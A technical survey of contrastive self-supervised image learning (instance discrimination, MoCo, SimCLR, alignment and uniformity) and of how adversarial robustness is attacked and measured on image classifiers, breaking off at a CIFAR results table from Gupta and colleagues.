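# Instance discrimination and adversarial robustness: do features learned by telling images apart resist attack?

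## Adversarial perturbations and how resistance to them is measured

Instance discrimination is a method of training an image network without labels. The network learns to tell each training image apart from all the others, even after random crops and colour changes, and so acquires features useful for other tasks. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, chosen to make a network err. Researchers disagree about whether instance discrimination produces features that resist such changes. Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, found these features more fragile than those learned from labels. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, tested several of the same training methods and found that features learned without labels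 were generally more robust. Both results are percentages of images classified correctly under attack, which are hard to interpret without knowing which attack was used and how much it could change each image.

### Encoders and what an attacker may do to them

An encoder is a network that turns an image into a feature vector, a list of numbers (2,048 in the common ResNet-50 design). An encoder trained without labels cannot name what is in a picture, so researchers put a classifier on top of it. In a linear probe, they freeze the encoder and train only a linear classifier on its features. In fine-tuning, they also train the encoder on the labelled task. Çağatan and colleagues prioritized the frozen set-up because it compares training methods more fairly. Fine-tuning changes the features, so a later test no longer measures the pretraining alone. In both set-ups, the attacker normally targets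 the encoder and classifier together, from pixels to class scores.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual formal definition. Given an image x that the classifier assigns to its correct class c, a distance d between images, and a perturbation budget ε, an adversarial example is any valid image z with d(x, z) ≤ ε that the classifier assigns to another class. Most studies use the ℓ∞ distance, the largest change to any single input value. With ε = 8/255, the attacker can change every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. The ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and budgets in the two distances are not interchangeable. Attackers are usually "white-box", meaning they know the network's architecture and weights. A "black-box" attacker can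 only submit images and look at the output, or build the attack on a substitute network.

### Why many tiny changes add up

The simplest explanation comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose a classifier computes a score by multiplying each input value by a weight and adding up the results. A standard ImageNet picture has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 inputs. Let every weight have size 0.001, some positive and some negative. The attacker raises each input that has a positive weight by 1/255 and lowers each input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Every one of these changes moves the score in the same direction, by 0.001/255, or about four millionths. Together they move it by

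150,528 × 0.001 × 1/255 ≈ 0.59.

In general, for n inputs with weights of average size m, the shift is ε·m·n, so it grows with the number of inputs even though no pixel changes by more than ε. Whether a shift of 0.59 changes the answer depends on how far ahead the correct class was.

Random noise of the same size has far less effect. If the sign of each change is random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift in this example is about 0.0015, some 390 times smaller than the shift from the chosen perturbation. A network may therefore remain accurate under random noise but fail under a chosen perturbation of the same size.

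### The standard attacks

A deep network is not a linear score, but one can treat it as linear in the neighbourhood of a given image. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues derived in this way, computes the gradient of the loss L with respect to the input and moves every input value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)).

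Here θ stands for the network's weights and y for the correct label. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a crude attack as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, which probably goes too far. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network is less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. The arithmetic above still explains why having many inputs helps the attacker, but it is not a full account of deep networks.

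If the loss surface bends, one long step is a poor way to climb it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short ones. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the attack starts from a random point within the budget and repeats

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) ),

where α is the step size and Π moves any value that has left the permitted range back to its edge. The choice of attack changes the result a good deal. One CIFAR-10 network of theirs, which they had trained to resist attacks, classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. At a budget of 8/255 it got 56.1% right under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

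PGD can also fail, for instance when the step size is wrong for the network. Croce and Hein therefore assembled AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that shorten their steps when progress stalls. One of these uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that is insensitive to the scale of the network's outputs. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead tries random changes, keeping those that help. An image counts as correctly classified only if the network still classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein tested 49 published networks without random components. Accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for 48 of them, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13.

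These attacks all compute a separate perturbation for each image, whereas a universal perturbation is a single fixed pattern added to every image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) built such patterns by going through training images one at a time. Whenever the current pattern failed to change an image's label, the method added the smallest extra change that would, then shrank the total back into the budget. A pattern that changed no pixel value by more than 10 steps altered the label that ResNet-152 gave to 84.0% of ImageNet validation images, none of which were used to make the pattern. Patterns also transferred between networks. One computed for VGG-19 changed more than half of the labels on each of the five other designs tested.

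A universal attack is more limited than a per-image attack at the same budget, since the per-image attacker could always use the universal pattern if they found nothing better. However, a universal attack is easier to carry out because it needs no new computation for each new image. A network can do well against one kind and badly against the other, so an average over both hides the difference.

### Choosing the budget

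The usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet, which has a thousand classes and larger images. Croce and Hein used both values. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, where 8/255 is the most commonly reported CIFAR-10 setting.

These numbers are conventions, and not everyone thinks they are good ones. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack at 8/255 alters images so strongly that even simple detectors catch nearly all the altered images, while other attacks succeed about as often and are harder to detect.

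Standard budgets are too large for comparing encoders that nobody has trained against attacks, because these networks lose almost all their accuracy at much smaller ones. Gupta and colleagues report that an ordinary supervised ResNet-50 falls from 76.71% on clean ImageNet images to 28.22% under PGD at 0.25/255, and to 0.65% at 1/255. At 4/255 practically every such network would score zero, so we couldn't tell which is sturdier. Researchers therefore use budgets as small as a quarter of one brightness step. An 8-bit image file cannot store a change that small, so we learn more from these tests about the geometry of the features than about any attack that could arrive as an ordinary picture.

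### Robust accuracy and relative drop

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right under a stated attack at a stated budget. Robust accuracy is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst possible attack at that budget, since a better attack could lower it.

Networks that differ in clean accuracy start from different heights, and for this reason Gupta and colleagues compare them by relative drop:

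relative drop = (clean accuracy − robust accuracy) / clean accuracy.

The two measures can rank the same pair of networks differently. Çağatan and colleagues tested a supervised ResNet-50 and one trained with SimCLR, a widely used form of instance discrimination, and averaged the results over several attacks on ImageNet. The supervised network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 34.5%, a relative drop of about 55%, and the SimCLR network's fell from 68.9% to 32.1%, a drop of about 53%. The supervised network has the higher robust accuracy, by 2.4 percentage points, but the SimCLR network has the smaller relative drop.

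Both rankings are reasonable, but they serve different purposes. Robust accuracy is the better basis for choosing which of the two models to deploy under attack, while there is reason to correct for clean accuracy when studying how a training method affects the stability of features. Even then, a low relative drop is impressive only if clean accuracy is also respectable. A classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image a cat is right 10% of the time with or without an attack, so its relative drop is zero. The gaps in the SimCLR example are too narrow to put much weight on either ranking.

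### Adversarial training

The most dependable way known to raise robust accuracy is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximization searches for the change δ that most increases the current network's loss, and the outer minimization searches for weights that keep the loss low even under that change. In practice, the trainer alternates between the two for each batch of images, first running PGD with the weights fixed (seven steps of 2/255 in the CIFAR-10 experiments), then updating the weights on the perturbed images as if they were ordinary training data.

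Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found many separate maxima with nearly the same loss. This suggests, but does not prove, that a gradient-based attacker would not find a nearby perturbation with much higher loss. The quality of the inner attack also matters, because when they trained with one-step FGSM at a large budget, the network adjusted to that narrow set of perturbations and had no resistance to PGD.

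Random noise is not an adequate substitute for an attack. In earlier experiments on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9% by training on FGSM images. Training with random noise of the same maximum size left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise.

Adversarial training makes a network more resistant to attack, but it lowers accuracy on clean images and requires more computation. The CIFAR-10 design that Mądry and colleagues used reaches 95.2% clean accuracy with normal training and 87.3% with adversarial training, which needs several extra passes through the network for every weight update. Later work has reduced the loss of clean accuracy and improved resistance. Croce and Hein measured 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack for the network by Mądry and colleagues. The top entry in a 2026 copy of the RobustBench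 table for CIFAR-10 reaches 73.71%, with 93.68% clean accuracy, and was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images.

### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

FGSM and PGD follow gradients. A defence that spoils the gradient will stop them even if adversarial examples are as plentiful as before, and this is gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which it comes about, each with a remedy for the attacker:

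- A step in the defence has no usable derivative, for example because it rounds values or counts votes. The attacker runs the defence as it stands and substitutes a smooth approximation of the step only when computing the gradient.
- The defence makes random choices, so that a single gradient is misleading. The attacker averages over many draws.
- The computation is so deep that the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables and avoids the long chain.

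Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences presented at ICLR 2018 as robust to white-box attacks and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two that did not rely on masking.

Masking can arise unintentionally. The cross-entropy loss has a gradient close to zero whenever the network gives the correct class a probability close to 1, and computer arithmetic then rounds it to exactly zero. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by a large constant has this effect without changing any of its decisions. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 defence with 93.52% clean accuracy. Its accuracy was 89.48% under their PGD variant with the cross-entropy loss, but 0.00% under the variant whose loss does not depend on the scale of the class scores.

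Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence may be masking gradients: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, an unlimited budget fails to bring accuracy to zero, random search finds adversarial examples that gradients miss, or a larger budget does not help the attacker. Many papers have treated the absence of these signs as stronger evidence than it is. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list does not cover every case of masking, so it cannot rule masking out.

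A defence must be tested against an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of that defence. AutoAttack is a good minimum, and its gradient-free attack catches some gradient masking, but it is the same for every network. RobustBench records an example in MeanSparse, an operation that its designers added to the network at the top of the table. Under AutoAttack, the combination scores 75.28%, an apparent gain over the 73.71% of the network alone. An attack that replaces the gradient of MeanSparse with an approximation lowers the score to 73.10%, which eliminates the gain.

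A defence can seem more robust than it is even when its designers have tested it with attacks adapted to it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the claimed accuracy of every one. Nearly all had already undergone some adaptive test by their designers, but often the designers had reused an attack that broke another defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues mostly used simpler attacks with a loss function suited to the defence, and no single attack would have worked on all thirteen. Against several defences that try to detect attacks, they chose a natural image from another class and perturbed the input until its features at an inner layer matched those of the chosen image.

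## How instance discrimination learns features without labels

A classifier trained on ImageNet with labels gives each picture a score for each of a thousand classes. Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance Discrimination*, started from the observation that, for a picture of a leopard, jaguar and cheetah also score high, while bookcase scores much lower. The labels don't indicate which classes look alike, so the network must have learned this from the images while learning to tell the classes apart.

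Wu and colleagues reasoned that if learning to separate classes reveals which classes are alike, learning to separate individual images might reveal which images are alike. They therefore treated every training image as its own class. This replaced ImageNet's 1,000 classes with about 1.2 million, each containing one image, and training no longer needed human labels.

Dosovitskiy, Fischer and colleagues (2014), in *Discriminative Unsupervised Feature Learning with Exemplar Convolutional Neural Networks*, had already tried the idea on a smaller scale. They cut 32 × 32 pixel patches out of unlabelled photographs and turned each patch into a class by shifting, rescaling and rotating it and changing its contrast and colour. Their larger networks, which they called Exemplar-CNNs, learned to separate 16,000 such classes, each containing 100 altered versions of a patch. This training teaches a network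 to ignore the alterations its designers chose. Dosovitskiy and colleagues warned that a network trained to ignore colour changes may be poor at telling black panthers from pumas. Adversarial perturbations are not among the alterations, so any resistance to them is a side effect.

### Comparing images with images

Exemplar-CNN ends in an ordinary classification layer, which learns one weight vector per class. Let v be the feature vector of an image and wⱼ the weight vector of class j. The probability that the image is a version of training image i is then

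P(i | v) = exp(wᵢ·v) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·v).

This is the parametric softmax. With one class per image it needs as many weight vectors as there are images, and those vectors are of no use for comparing images from outside the training set. Wu and colleagues replaced each weight vector with the feature vector of the training image itself:

P(i | v) = exp(vᵢ·v / τ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ·v / τ).

This version is called non-parametric because the classification layer has no weights of its own. The encoder produces 128 numbers per image and scales them to a vector of length 1, so every image is a point on a sphere in 128 dimensions. The product vⱼ·v is the cosine of the angle between two images' vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. Training minimizes the sum of −log P(i | f(xᵢ)) over all training images xᵢ, where f is the encoder. The loss is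 low when each image lies close to its own stored vector and far from those of other images.

The temperature τ sets how much a difference in similarity counts. Suppose there are only three training images, and an altered version of the first has a similarity of 0.9 to the first, 0.5 to the second and 0.1 to the third. At a temperature of 1, the probability of the first image is

e^0.9 / (e^0.9 + e^0.5 + e^0.1) ≈ 0.47.

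At a temperature of 0.07, the value Wu and colleagues used, the same three similarities give a probability of about 0.997. A low temperature is necessary with a realistic number of images. Similarities range only from −1 to 1, so at a temperature of 1 the correct image among 1.2 million could never get a probability above about six in a million, even if it matched perfectly and all the others pointed the opposite way. The loss would then be nearly the same for a good encoder as for a bad one.

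### The memory bank and sampled negatives

The sum in the denominator uses the feature vector of every training image. Running the encoder over all of ImageNet at each training step would take too much computation, so Wu and colleagues keep the vectors in a memory bank, a table with one entry per image. The entries start as random unit vectors. When training reaches image i, the encoder computes a fresh vector for it, the optimizer updates the encoder's weights, and the fresh vector overwrites entry i. At 128 numbers per image, the memory bank for all of ImageNet takes up about 600 MB.

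Even with stored vectors, each step would involve more than a million comparisons per image. Wu and colleagues avoid this with noise-contrastive estimation, which turns the choice among n images into a series of yes-or-no questions. Given image i and a vector v from the bank, does v belong to i, or did it come from a random draw? If random draws are m times as common as genuine matches, and every entry is equally likely to come up, the probability of a genuine match is

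h(i, v) = P(i | v) / (P(i | v) + m/n).

For each image, training raises h for the image's own entry and lowers it for m randomly drawn entries. The denominator of P still sums over all n images, but Wu and colleagues estimate it from random samples in the first few batches and treat it as a constant after that. The amount of computation per image then depends on m, which they set to 4,096, rather than on the size of the training set.

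Because each class contains a single image, training visits each class only once per epoch (one pass through the training set), which makes the loss swing up and down. Wu and colleagues added a penalty, λ‖vᵢ(new) − vᵢ(stored)‖², for moving an image's features far from where they were at the last visit. This penalty, which they call proximal regularisation, made training smoother and faster and improved the features. It shrinks towards zero as the features settle.

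The stored vector usually comes from a different random crop than the fresh one. In *Unsupervised Feature Learning in Remote Sensing*, Reite, Kangas and colleagues (2019) applied the method to satellite images and pointed out that the two vectors cannot coincide until the encoder ignores the random alterations. The alterations therefore keep giving the encoder something to learn beyond spreading the images over the sphere.

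### The weighted vote of the neighbours

Wu and colleagues use labels only after training, to classify new images with a k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) classifier. It computes the new image's feature vector, finds the k = 200 entries in the memory bank with the highest cosine similarity s to it, and adds a weight of exp(s/τ) to the total for each entry's label. It then picks the class with the largest total. With τ = 0.07 again, the weight rises so steeply with similarity that one neighbour at 0.9 outweighs four at 0.8. An exhaustive search through all 1.28 million entries took 20 milliseconds per image on a single graphics card.

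The number of voters still matters when classes differ greatly in size. In Reite and colleagues' satellite data, buildings and small cars made up almost 90% of the training images. With too many voters, the common classes outvote the rare ones despite the weights. Reite and colleagues used 50 voters.

Wu and colleagues preferred this nearest-neighbour classifier to a linear probe because it uses the distances that training shapes, and there is no obvious reason why features trained to tell single images apart should let a linear boundary separate classes. Other researchers have since used neighbour votes to classify images under attack.

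### How well it worked

CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, is small enough to compute the full sum without sampling. Wu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on this dataset in several ways and measured its accuracy with a linear classifier and with the kNN vote.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Linear classifier | kNN vote |
|---|---|---|
| Parametric softmax | 60.3% | 63.0% |
| Non-parametric softmax, all images | 75.4% | 80.8% |
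| Noise-contrastive estimation, 1 negative | 44.3% | 42.5% |
| 10 negatives | 60.2% | 63.4% |
| 512 negatives | 64.3% | 78.4% |
| 4,096 negatives | 70.2% | 80.4% |

Sampling 4,096 negatives costs the kNN classifier almost nothing compared with using all 49,999. The linear classifier loses about five points.

On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained without labels reached 46.5% accuracy with the kNN vote and 54.0% with a linear classifier on the larger feature maps beneath the 128-dimensional output. Both results were far better than those of earlier methods without labels, but well below the roughly 76% that the same architecture reaches with supervised training. An untrained network scores 3.5% with the kNN vote. Accuracy kept rising as the training loss fell, which is some evidence that telling images apart and recognising classes have much in common.

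Wu and colleagues found that even when none of a test image's ten nearest training images had the right class, those neighbours still resembled it. The features evidently capture how an image looks, and reflect its class only as far as the class is visible.

### Whether the weight vectors were the problem

Wu and colleagues credited the jump from 63.0% to 80.8% to dropping the weight vectors. Cao, Xie and colleagues (2020) disagreed in *Parametric Instance Classification for Unsupervised Visual Feature Learning*. They went back to one learned weight vector per image and added three components that had since become common: a softmax over cosine similarities with a temperature, stronger random alterations, and a small two-layer network between the encoder and the loss. With all three, a linear probe reached 66.2% after 200 epochs on ImageNet. It reached 60.5% without the two-layer network,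 62.3% without the stronger alterations, and only 46.5% without the cosine softmax.

This makes it doubtful that the weight vectors themselves were the cause. Wu and colleagues' parametric formula lacks the unit-length vectors and temperature of their non-parametric one, so their comparison may have changed several things at once. Cao and colleagues also found that returning to each image sooner helps. They trained on a window of 131,072 images that slid gradually through the data, which added seven points after 50 epochs but only 0.4 after 1,600. With the longer training, their method scored 70.8%, against 69.3% for SimCLR and 71.1% for MoCo v2, the leading non-parametric methods of the time. The essential part seems to be the task of telling images apart, and the memory bank is one convenient way to set it up.

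Cao and colleagues also compared which parts of an image most strongly activate their encoder and a supervised one. These regions were usually similar, but in pictures with several objects, the supervised encoder tended to respond mainly to the labeled object, while theirs tended to respond to all of the objects.

### MoCo, SimCLR and InfoNCE

The memory bank has a weakness of its own. Each entry dates from the last time its image came up, so the entries come from many different states of the encoder over the past epoch, and comparing a fresh vector with them is a little like measuring with several rulers. MoCo, which He, Fan and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, reduces the mismatch with a second encoder that changes slowly. After each step its weights θₖ move a small way towards the weights θ_q of the main encoder:

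θₖ ← 0.999 θₖ + 0.001 θ_q.

The slow encoder supplies the negatives, and a queue holds its most recent 65,536 vectors. Each new batch replaces the oldest one. To form a positive pair, MoCo makes two random versions of the same image and sends one through each encoder. Each version is a random crop, which MoCo then randomly recolours, flips or turns grey.

He and colleagues train with InfoNCE, the form of contrastive loss that most later work shares. For a feature vector q, its positive partner k₊ and M negatives,

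L = −log [ exp(q·k₊/τ) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/τ) ],

where the sum runs over the positive partner and the M negatives. This is the non-parametric softmax of Wu and colleagues with a sample in place of the full training set, and it amounts to picking the right partner out of M + 1 candidates.

Kaiming He and colleagues separated the effects using linear probes on ImageNet. Their reproduction of the method of Wu and colleagues reached 54.3% accuracy. Keeping the memory bank but using InfoNCE with 65,536 negatives gave 58.0%, and replacing the bank with the queue and slow encoder gave 60.6%. Accuracy also depended on how slowly the second encoder changed. In a smaller experiment with 4,096 negatives, accuracy was 59.0% with a momentum factor of 0.999 and 55.2% with 0.9, and training failed when the second encoder simply copied the first.

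Kaiming He and colleagues also found that the network could take a shortcut. Batch normalisation, a standard component of ResNets, rescales each image's activations using averages over the batch. With it in place, the loss fell easily but the features were poor, probably because these averages left a trace in the feature vectors that let the network match two versions of an image without using its content. Processing the two versions in differently shuffled batches solved the problem. Any cue that identifies an image can lower the loss, whether or not a person would see it.

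As Cao and colleagues describe it, SimCLR, from 2020, passes both versions of an image through the same encoder and uses the other images in the current batch as negatives, without a bank or a queue. The negatives are therefore always up to date, but their number depends on the batch size, so SimCLR needs large batches, for instance of 4,096 images. SimCLR also introduced the stronger alterations and the two-layer network, or projection head, that Cao and colleagues borrowed. After training, users discard the head and keep the encoder. MoCo v2 added the stronger alterations and the projection head to MoCo and raised linear-probe accuracy from 60.6% to 71.1%. Part of that gain comes from longer training, since MoCo v2 scores 67.5% at the original 200 epochs.

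### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, separated what the contrastive loss rewards into two properties. Alignment means that the two versions of an image have nearly the same features. Uniformity means that the features of different images spread evenly over the sphere. Each has a measure, and lower is better for both:

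L_align = average over positive pairs of ‖f(x) − f(y)‖^α,

L_uniform = log of the average, over random pairs of images, of exp(−t‖f(x) − f(y)‖²),

with α and t positive constants. If the encoder gives every image the same features, L_align is 0, which is perfect, but L_uniform is also 0, which is the worst possible value. L_uniform falls as the images move apart.

Wang and Isola proved that these two properties are what InfoNCE comes down to when there are very many negatives. As M grows, the loss minus log M approaches

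−(1/τ) · E[f(x)·f(y)] + E[ log E[exp(f(x⁻)·f(x)/τ)] ],

where E stands for an average, x and y form a positive pair, and x⁻ is an independent random image. Only a perfectly aligned encoder minimizes the first term. A perfectly uniform encoder, where one exists, minimizes the second. The gap to the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, so it takes about four times as many negatives to halve it. This fits the finding of He and colleagues that more negatives helped in every set-up they tried.

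The same analysis shows why the vectors need a fixed length. Without that constraint, an encoder could lower the loss by multiplying all its features by a large number, which would make the softmax arbitrarily sharp without improving how the images are arranged.

Wang and Isola made the two properties visible by training small networks to map CIFAR-10 images to points on a circle. The contrastive network spread the images more evenly than a supervised or untrained one and kept positive pairs close together. They also trained encoders directly on measures of the two properties, without a contrastive loss, and the resulting features did as well or better on later tasks.

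Perfect alignment and perfect uniformity cannot both be achieved with a finite training set, because perfect alignment sends all versions of an image to a single point, and finitely many points cannot cover a sphere evenly. In SimCLR and MoCo v2, the loss acts on the output of the projection head, whereas robustness tests usually attack a classifier on the encoder's features, one stage earlier. Those features may be less aligned or less uniform than the theory suggests.

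### Why images of the same class become neighbours

The loss pushes all different images apart, including two pictures of the same breed of dog. With C equally common classes, a random negative has the same class as the image in question about once in C draws. That is one in a thousand on ImageNet, which still means some 65 false negatives among the 65,536 vectors in MoCo's queue. On CIFAR-10 it is one in ten. When Wu and colleagues used the full softmax there, 4,999 of the 49,999 negatives for each image were false, and the kNN vote was nonetheless right 80.8% of the time. (Gupta and colleagues blame false negatives for the fragility that they measured.)

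Alignment and uniformity do not explain this result, as *Chaos is a Ladder* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves with a counterexample. The counterexample is an encoder that maps all versions of an image to the same point but places the points for different images at random on the sphere. It is perfectly aligned and as uniform as the data allow, so it minimizes InfoNCE, yet a classifier on its features does hardly better than guessing. An encoder can therefore minimize the loss by memorizing every image without learning which images are similar, so something other than the loss must favour the useful solution.

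One possible explanation is the network's limited capacity. Reite and colleagues argue informally that an encoder has a finite number of filters, and that images that activate the same filters must end up close together. To place two similar images of leopards on opposite sides of the sphere, the network would have to respond to the small differences between them and ignore everything they share. Doing so for a million images would take more filters than it has. Placing similar images a short distance apart is much easier and still keeps the loss fairly low.

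Wang, Zhang and colleagues propose a different mechanism, which depends on the random alterations. Contrastive methods crop images much more aggressively than supervised training does. Tight crops of two different cars may each show only a wheel, and if the crops look the same, the encoder gives them the same features. Alignment ties each crop to its own car, so the two cars are drawn together although no positive pair ever contained both. A third car may be linked to the second by a similar headlight. If such links connect all the images of a class, alignment gathers the whole class. Images of cars and pens have few crops that look alike, so they stay apart.

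They turn this into a guarantee, on the assumption that cropping and recolouring never change an image's true class. Let L_class be the loss of a classifier that compares each image with the average features of each class. Then

L_class + log(M/C) ≤ L_InfoNCE + √V + a term of order 1/√M,

where V is the variance of the features within a class. A low contrastive loss therefore guarantees good classification only if V is small, and overlapping crops are what makes it small. The theory also predicts a best strength for the alterations. Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, extend it to encoders that are only roughly aligned and examine this prediction both in theory and on real images. If the alterations are too weak, images of the same class remain unconnected, and if they are too strong, images of different classes begin to overlap as well.

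*Perfect Alignment May be Poisonous to Graph Contrastive Learning* (2023) reports a 2022 objection that overlap is rare in practice, even with strong alterations. It adds that strong alterations make alignment harder, so the theory's two conditions are hard to meet together. The objection has some merit, because the formal definition says two images overlap only if some alteration of one exactly equals some alteration of the other, and two photographs of wheels will practically never match in every pixel.

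The mechanism probably still holds in a weaker form, in which the encoder gives similar features to crops that are merely similar. But this form relies again on the assumption about the network itself, so each explanation seems to depend on the other. Both require that ordinary, visibly similar images have similar features. Neither rules out an attack in which a well-chosen perturbation, too small to see, moves an image far across the sphere, because random crops and colour changes almost never produce such a perturbation during training.

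### Related methods without negative pairs

Studies of robustness often test BYOL, SwAV, DINO, Barlow Twins and VICReg alongside SimCLR and MoCo. These five methods also reward agreement between altered versions of an image, but without using negative pairs. Each therefore needs another way to avoid collapse, in which the encoder gives every image the same features and reaches perfect agreement without learning anything.

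BYOL (2020) is the closest to MoCo. It has a main network and a second network that is a slowly moving average of the main one. A small extra network on top of the main network predicts the features the averaged network gives the other version of the image. Only the main network learns from the error. According to a theoretical analysis cited by Zhang and colleagues, the moving average and the one-sided learning prevent collapse.

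SwAV (2020) and DINO (2021) compare groups instead of features. SwAV learns a set of reference vectors, called prototypes, and assigns the images in each batch to them in roughly equal shares. The network learns to predict the assignment of one version of an image from another version, and the equal shares prevent every image from being assigned to the same prototype. DINO trains a student network to reproduce the output of a teacher, whose weights are a moving average of the student's. This output is a set of probabilities over many categories that are not defined in advance. Subtracting a running average from the teacher's scores stops one category from dominating, and a low temperature stops the probabilities from all becoming equal.

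Barlow Twins and VICReg (both 2021) work on the individual numbers in the feature vector. For a batch of images, Barlow Twins computes the correlation between each feature of the first versions and each feature of the second versions. It pushes the correlation of a feature with itself towards 1 and the correlation between different features towards 0. A feature that never varies cannot correlate with anything, so a collapsed encoder scores badly. VICReg uses three separate terms for the same aims. One draws the two versions of an image together, one penalizes any feature that varies too little across the batch, and one penalizes features that vary together.

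None of the five methods pushes an image away from another particular image, so they have no false negatives in the strict sense. Comparing them with SimCLR can therefore help test whether false negatives weaken the features, although the methods also differ from SimCLR in several other ways.

### Self-supervised pretraining in 2025

By 2025, training without labels had advanced well beyond the encoders of 2018 to 2021. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta encoder with 6.7 billion parameters, nearly 300 times as many as a ResNet-50, and traces its lineage to Exemplar-CNN and to Wu and colleagues. The team started with about 17 billion Instagram images, selected 1,689 million that cover visual concepts evenly, and added images similar to those in established collections, along with some public datasets. In a shortened training run, the features reached 84.6% accuracy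 on ImageNet with a kNN vote and 87.2% with a linear probe, compared with 46.5% and 54.0% for Wu and colleagues.

The difference cannot be attributed to a better loss alone, because DINOv3 also used a larger network and training set, and a tenth of its training batches consisted entirely of ImageNet images, without their labels. Data selection also mattered, since training on the unselected pool gave only 80.1% with the kNN vote.

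The loss no longer contains instance discrimination in its original form. It combines DINO's agreement between student and teacher with a task in which the student predicts the teacher's features for hidden parts of the image. A third, smaller term spreads the features of each batch evenly over the space, with much the same aim as uniformity. Very long training improved classification but degraded the features of image patches. Siméoni and colleagues countered this with another loss that keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier state of the network. They report that the finished encoder performs about as well as encoders trained on captioned images on whole-image tasks, and considerably better on tasks such as outlining objects. They also trained smaller encoders to imitate the large one, because few users can run one that size.

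## The case that these features are more fragile than supervised ones

Gupta and colleagues argue that false negatives, pairs of same-class images that training pushes apart, make the features easier to attack than features learned from labels. They reason that pushing every image away from every other makes the encoder spread single images evenly over the sphere. Images of one class then lie almost as far from each other as from images of other classes, so each class covers a wide region and the gaps between classes are narrow. Many images end up so close to a class boundary that a small perturbation carries them across it.

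Supervised contrastive learning uses the same kind of loss as instance discrimination, but labels determine which images form pairs. All images of a class attract each other, and only images of different classes repel. This spreads out the classes instead of the individual images, so each class can shrink into a tight cluster with a wide gap around it.

The claim that negative pairs spread features evenly relies on Wang and Isola's proof about InfoNCE with very many negatives. Gupta and colleagues support the rest of the argument with a short geometric derivation and, more convincingly, a series of experiments.

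### Networks trained side by side on CIFAR

Public encoders differ in training length, random alterations and much else, so Gupta and colleagues trained their own on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. They trained ResNet-50 networks in three ways: with the usual cross-entropy loss on labels, with supervised contrastive learning, and with SimCLR. They trained each network for 1,000 epochs and averaged each result over five runs. They also used the same random alterations for all three methods, except for weaker colour changes with cross-entropy.

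| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 1/255 | PGD, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | FGSM, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 95.4% | 18.6% | 15.7% | 29.6% |
| CIFAR-10, supervised contrastive | 95.5% | 24.3% | 18.4% | 38.8% |
| CIFAR-10, self-supervised | 92.7% | 13.7% | 8.3% | 26.8% |
| CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | 74.9% | 13.6% | 11.5% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-100, supervised contrastive | 76.3% | 11.9% | 9.2% | 12.6% |
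| CIFAR-100, self-supervised | 68.9% | 8.7% | 4.4% | 9.4% |

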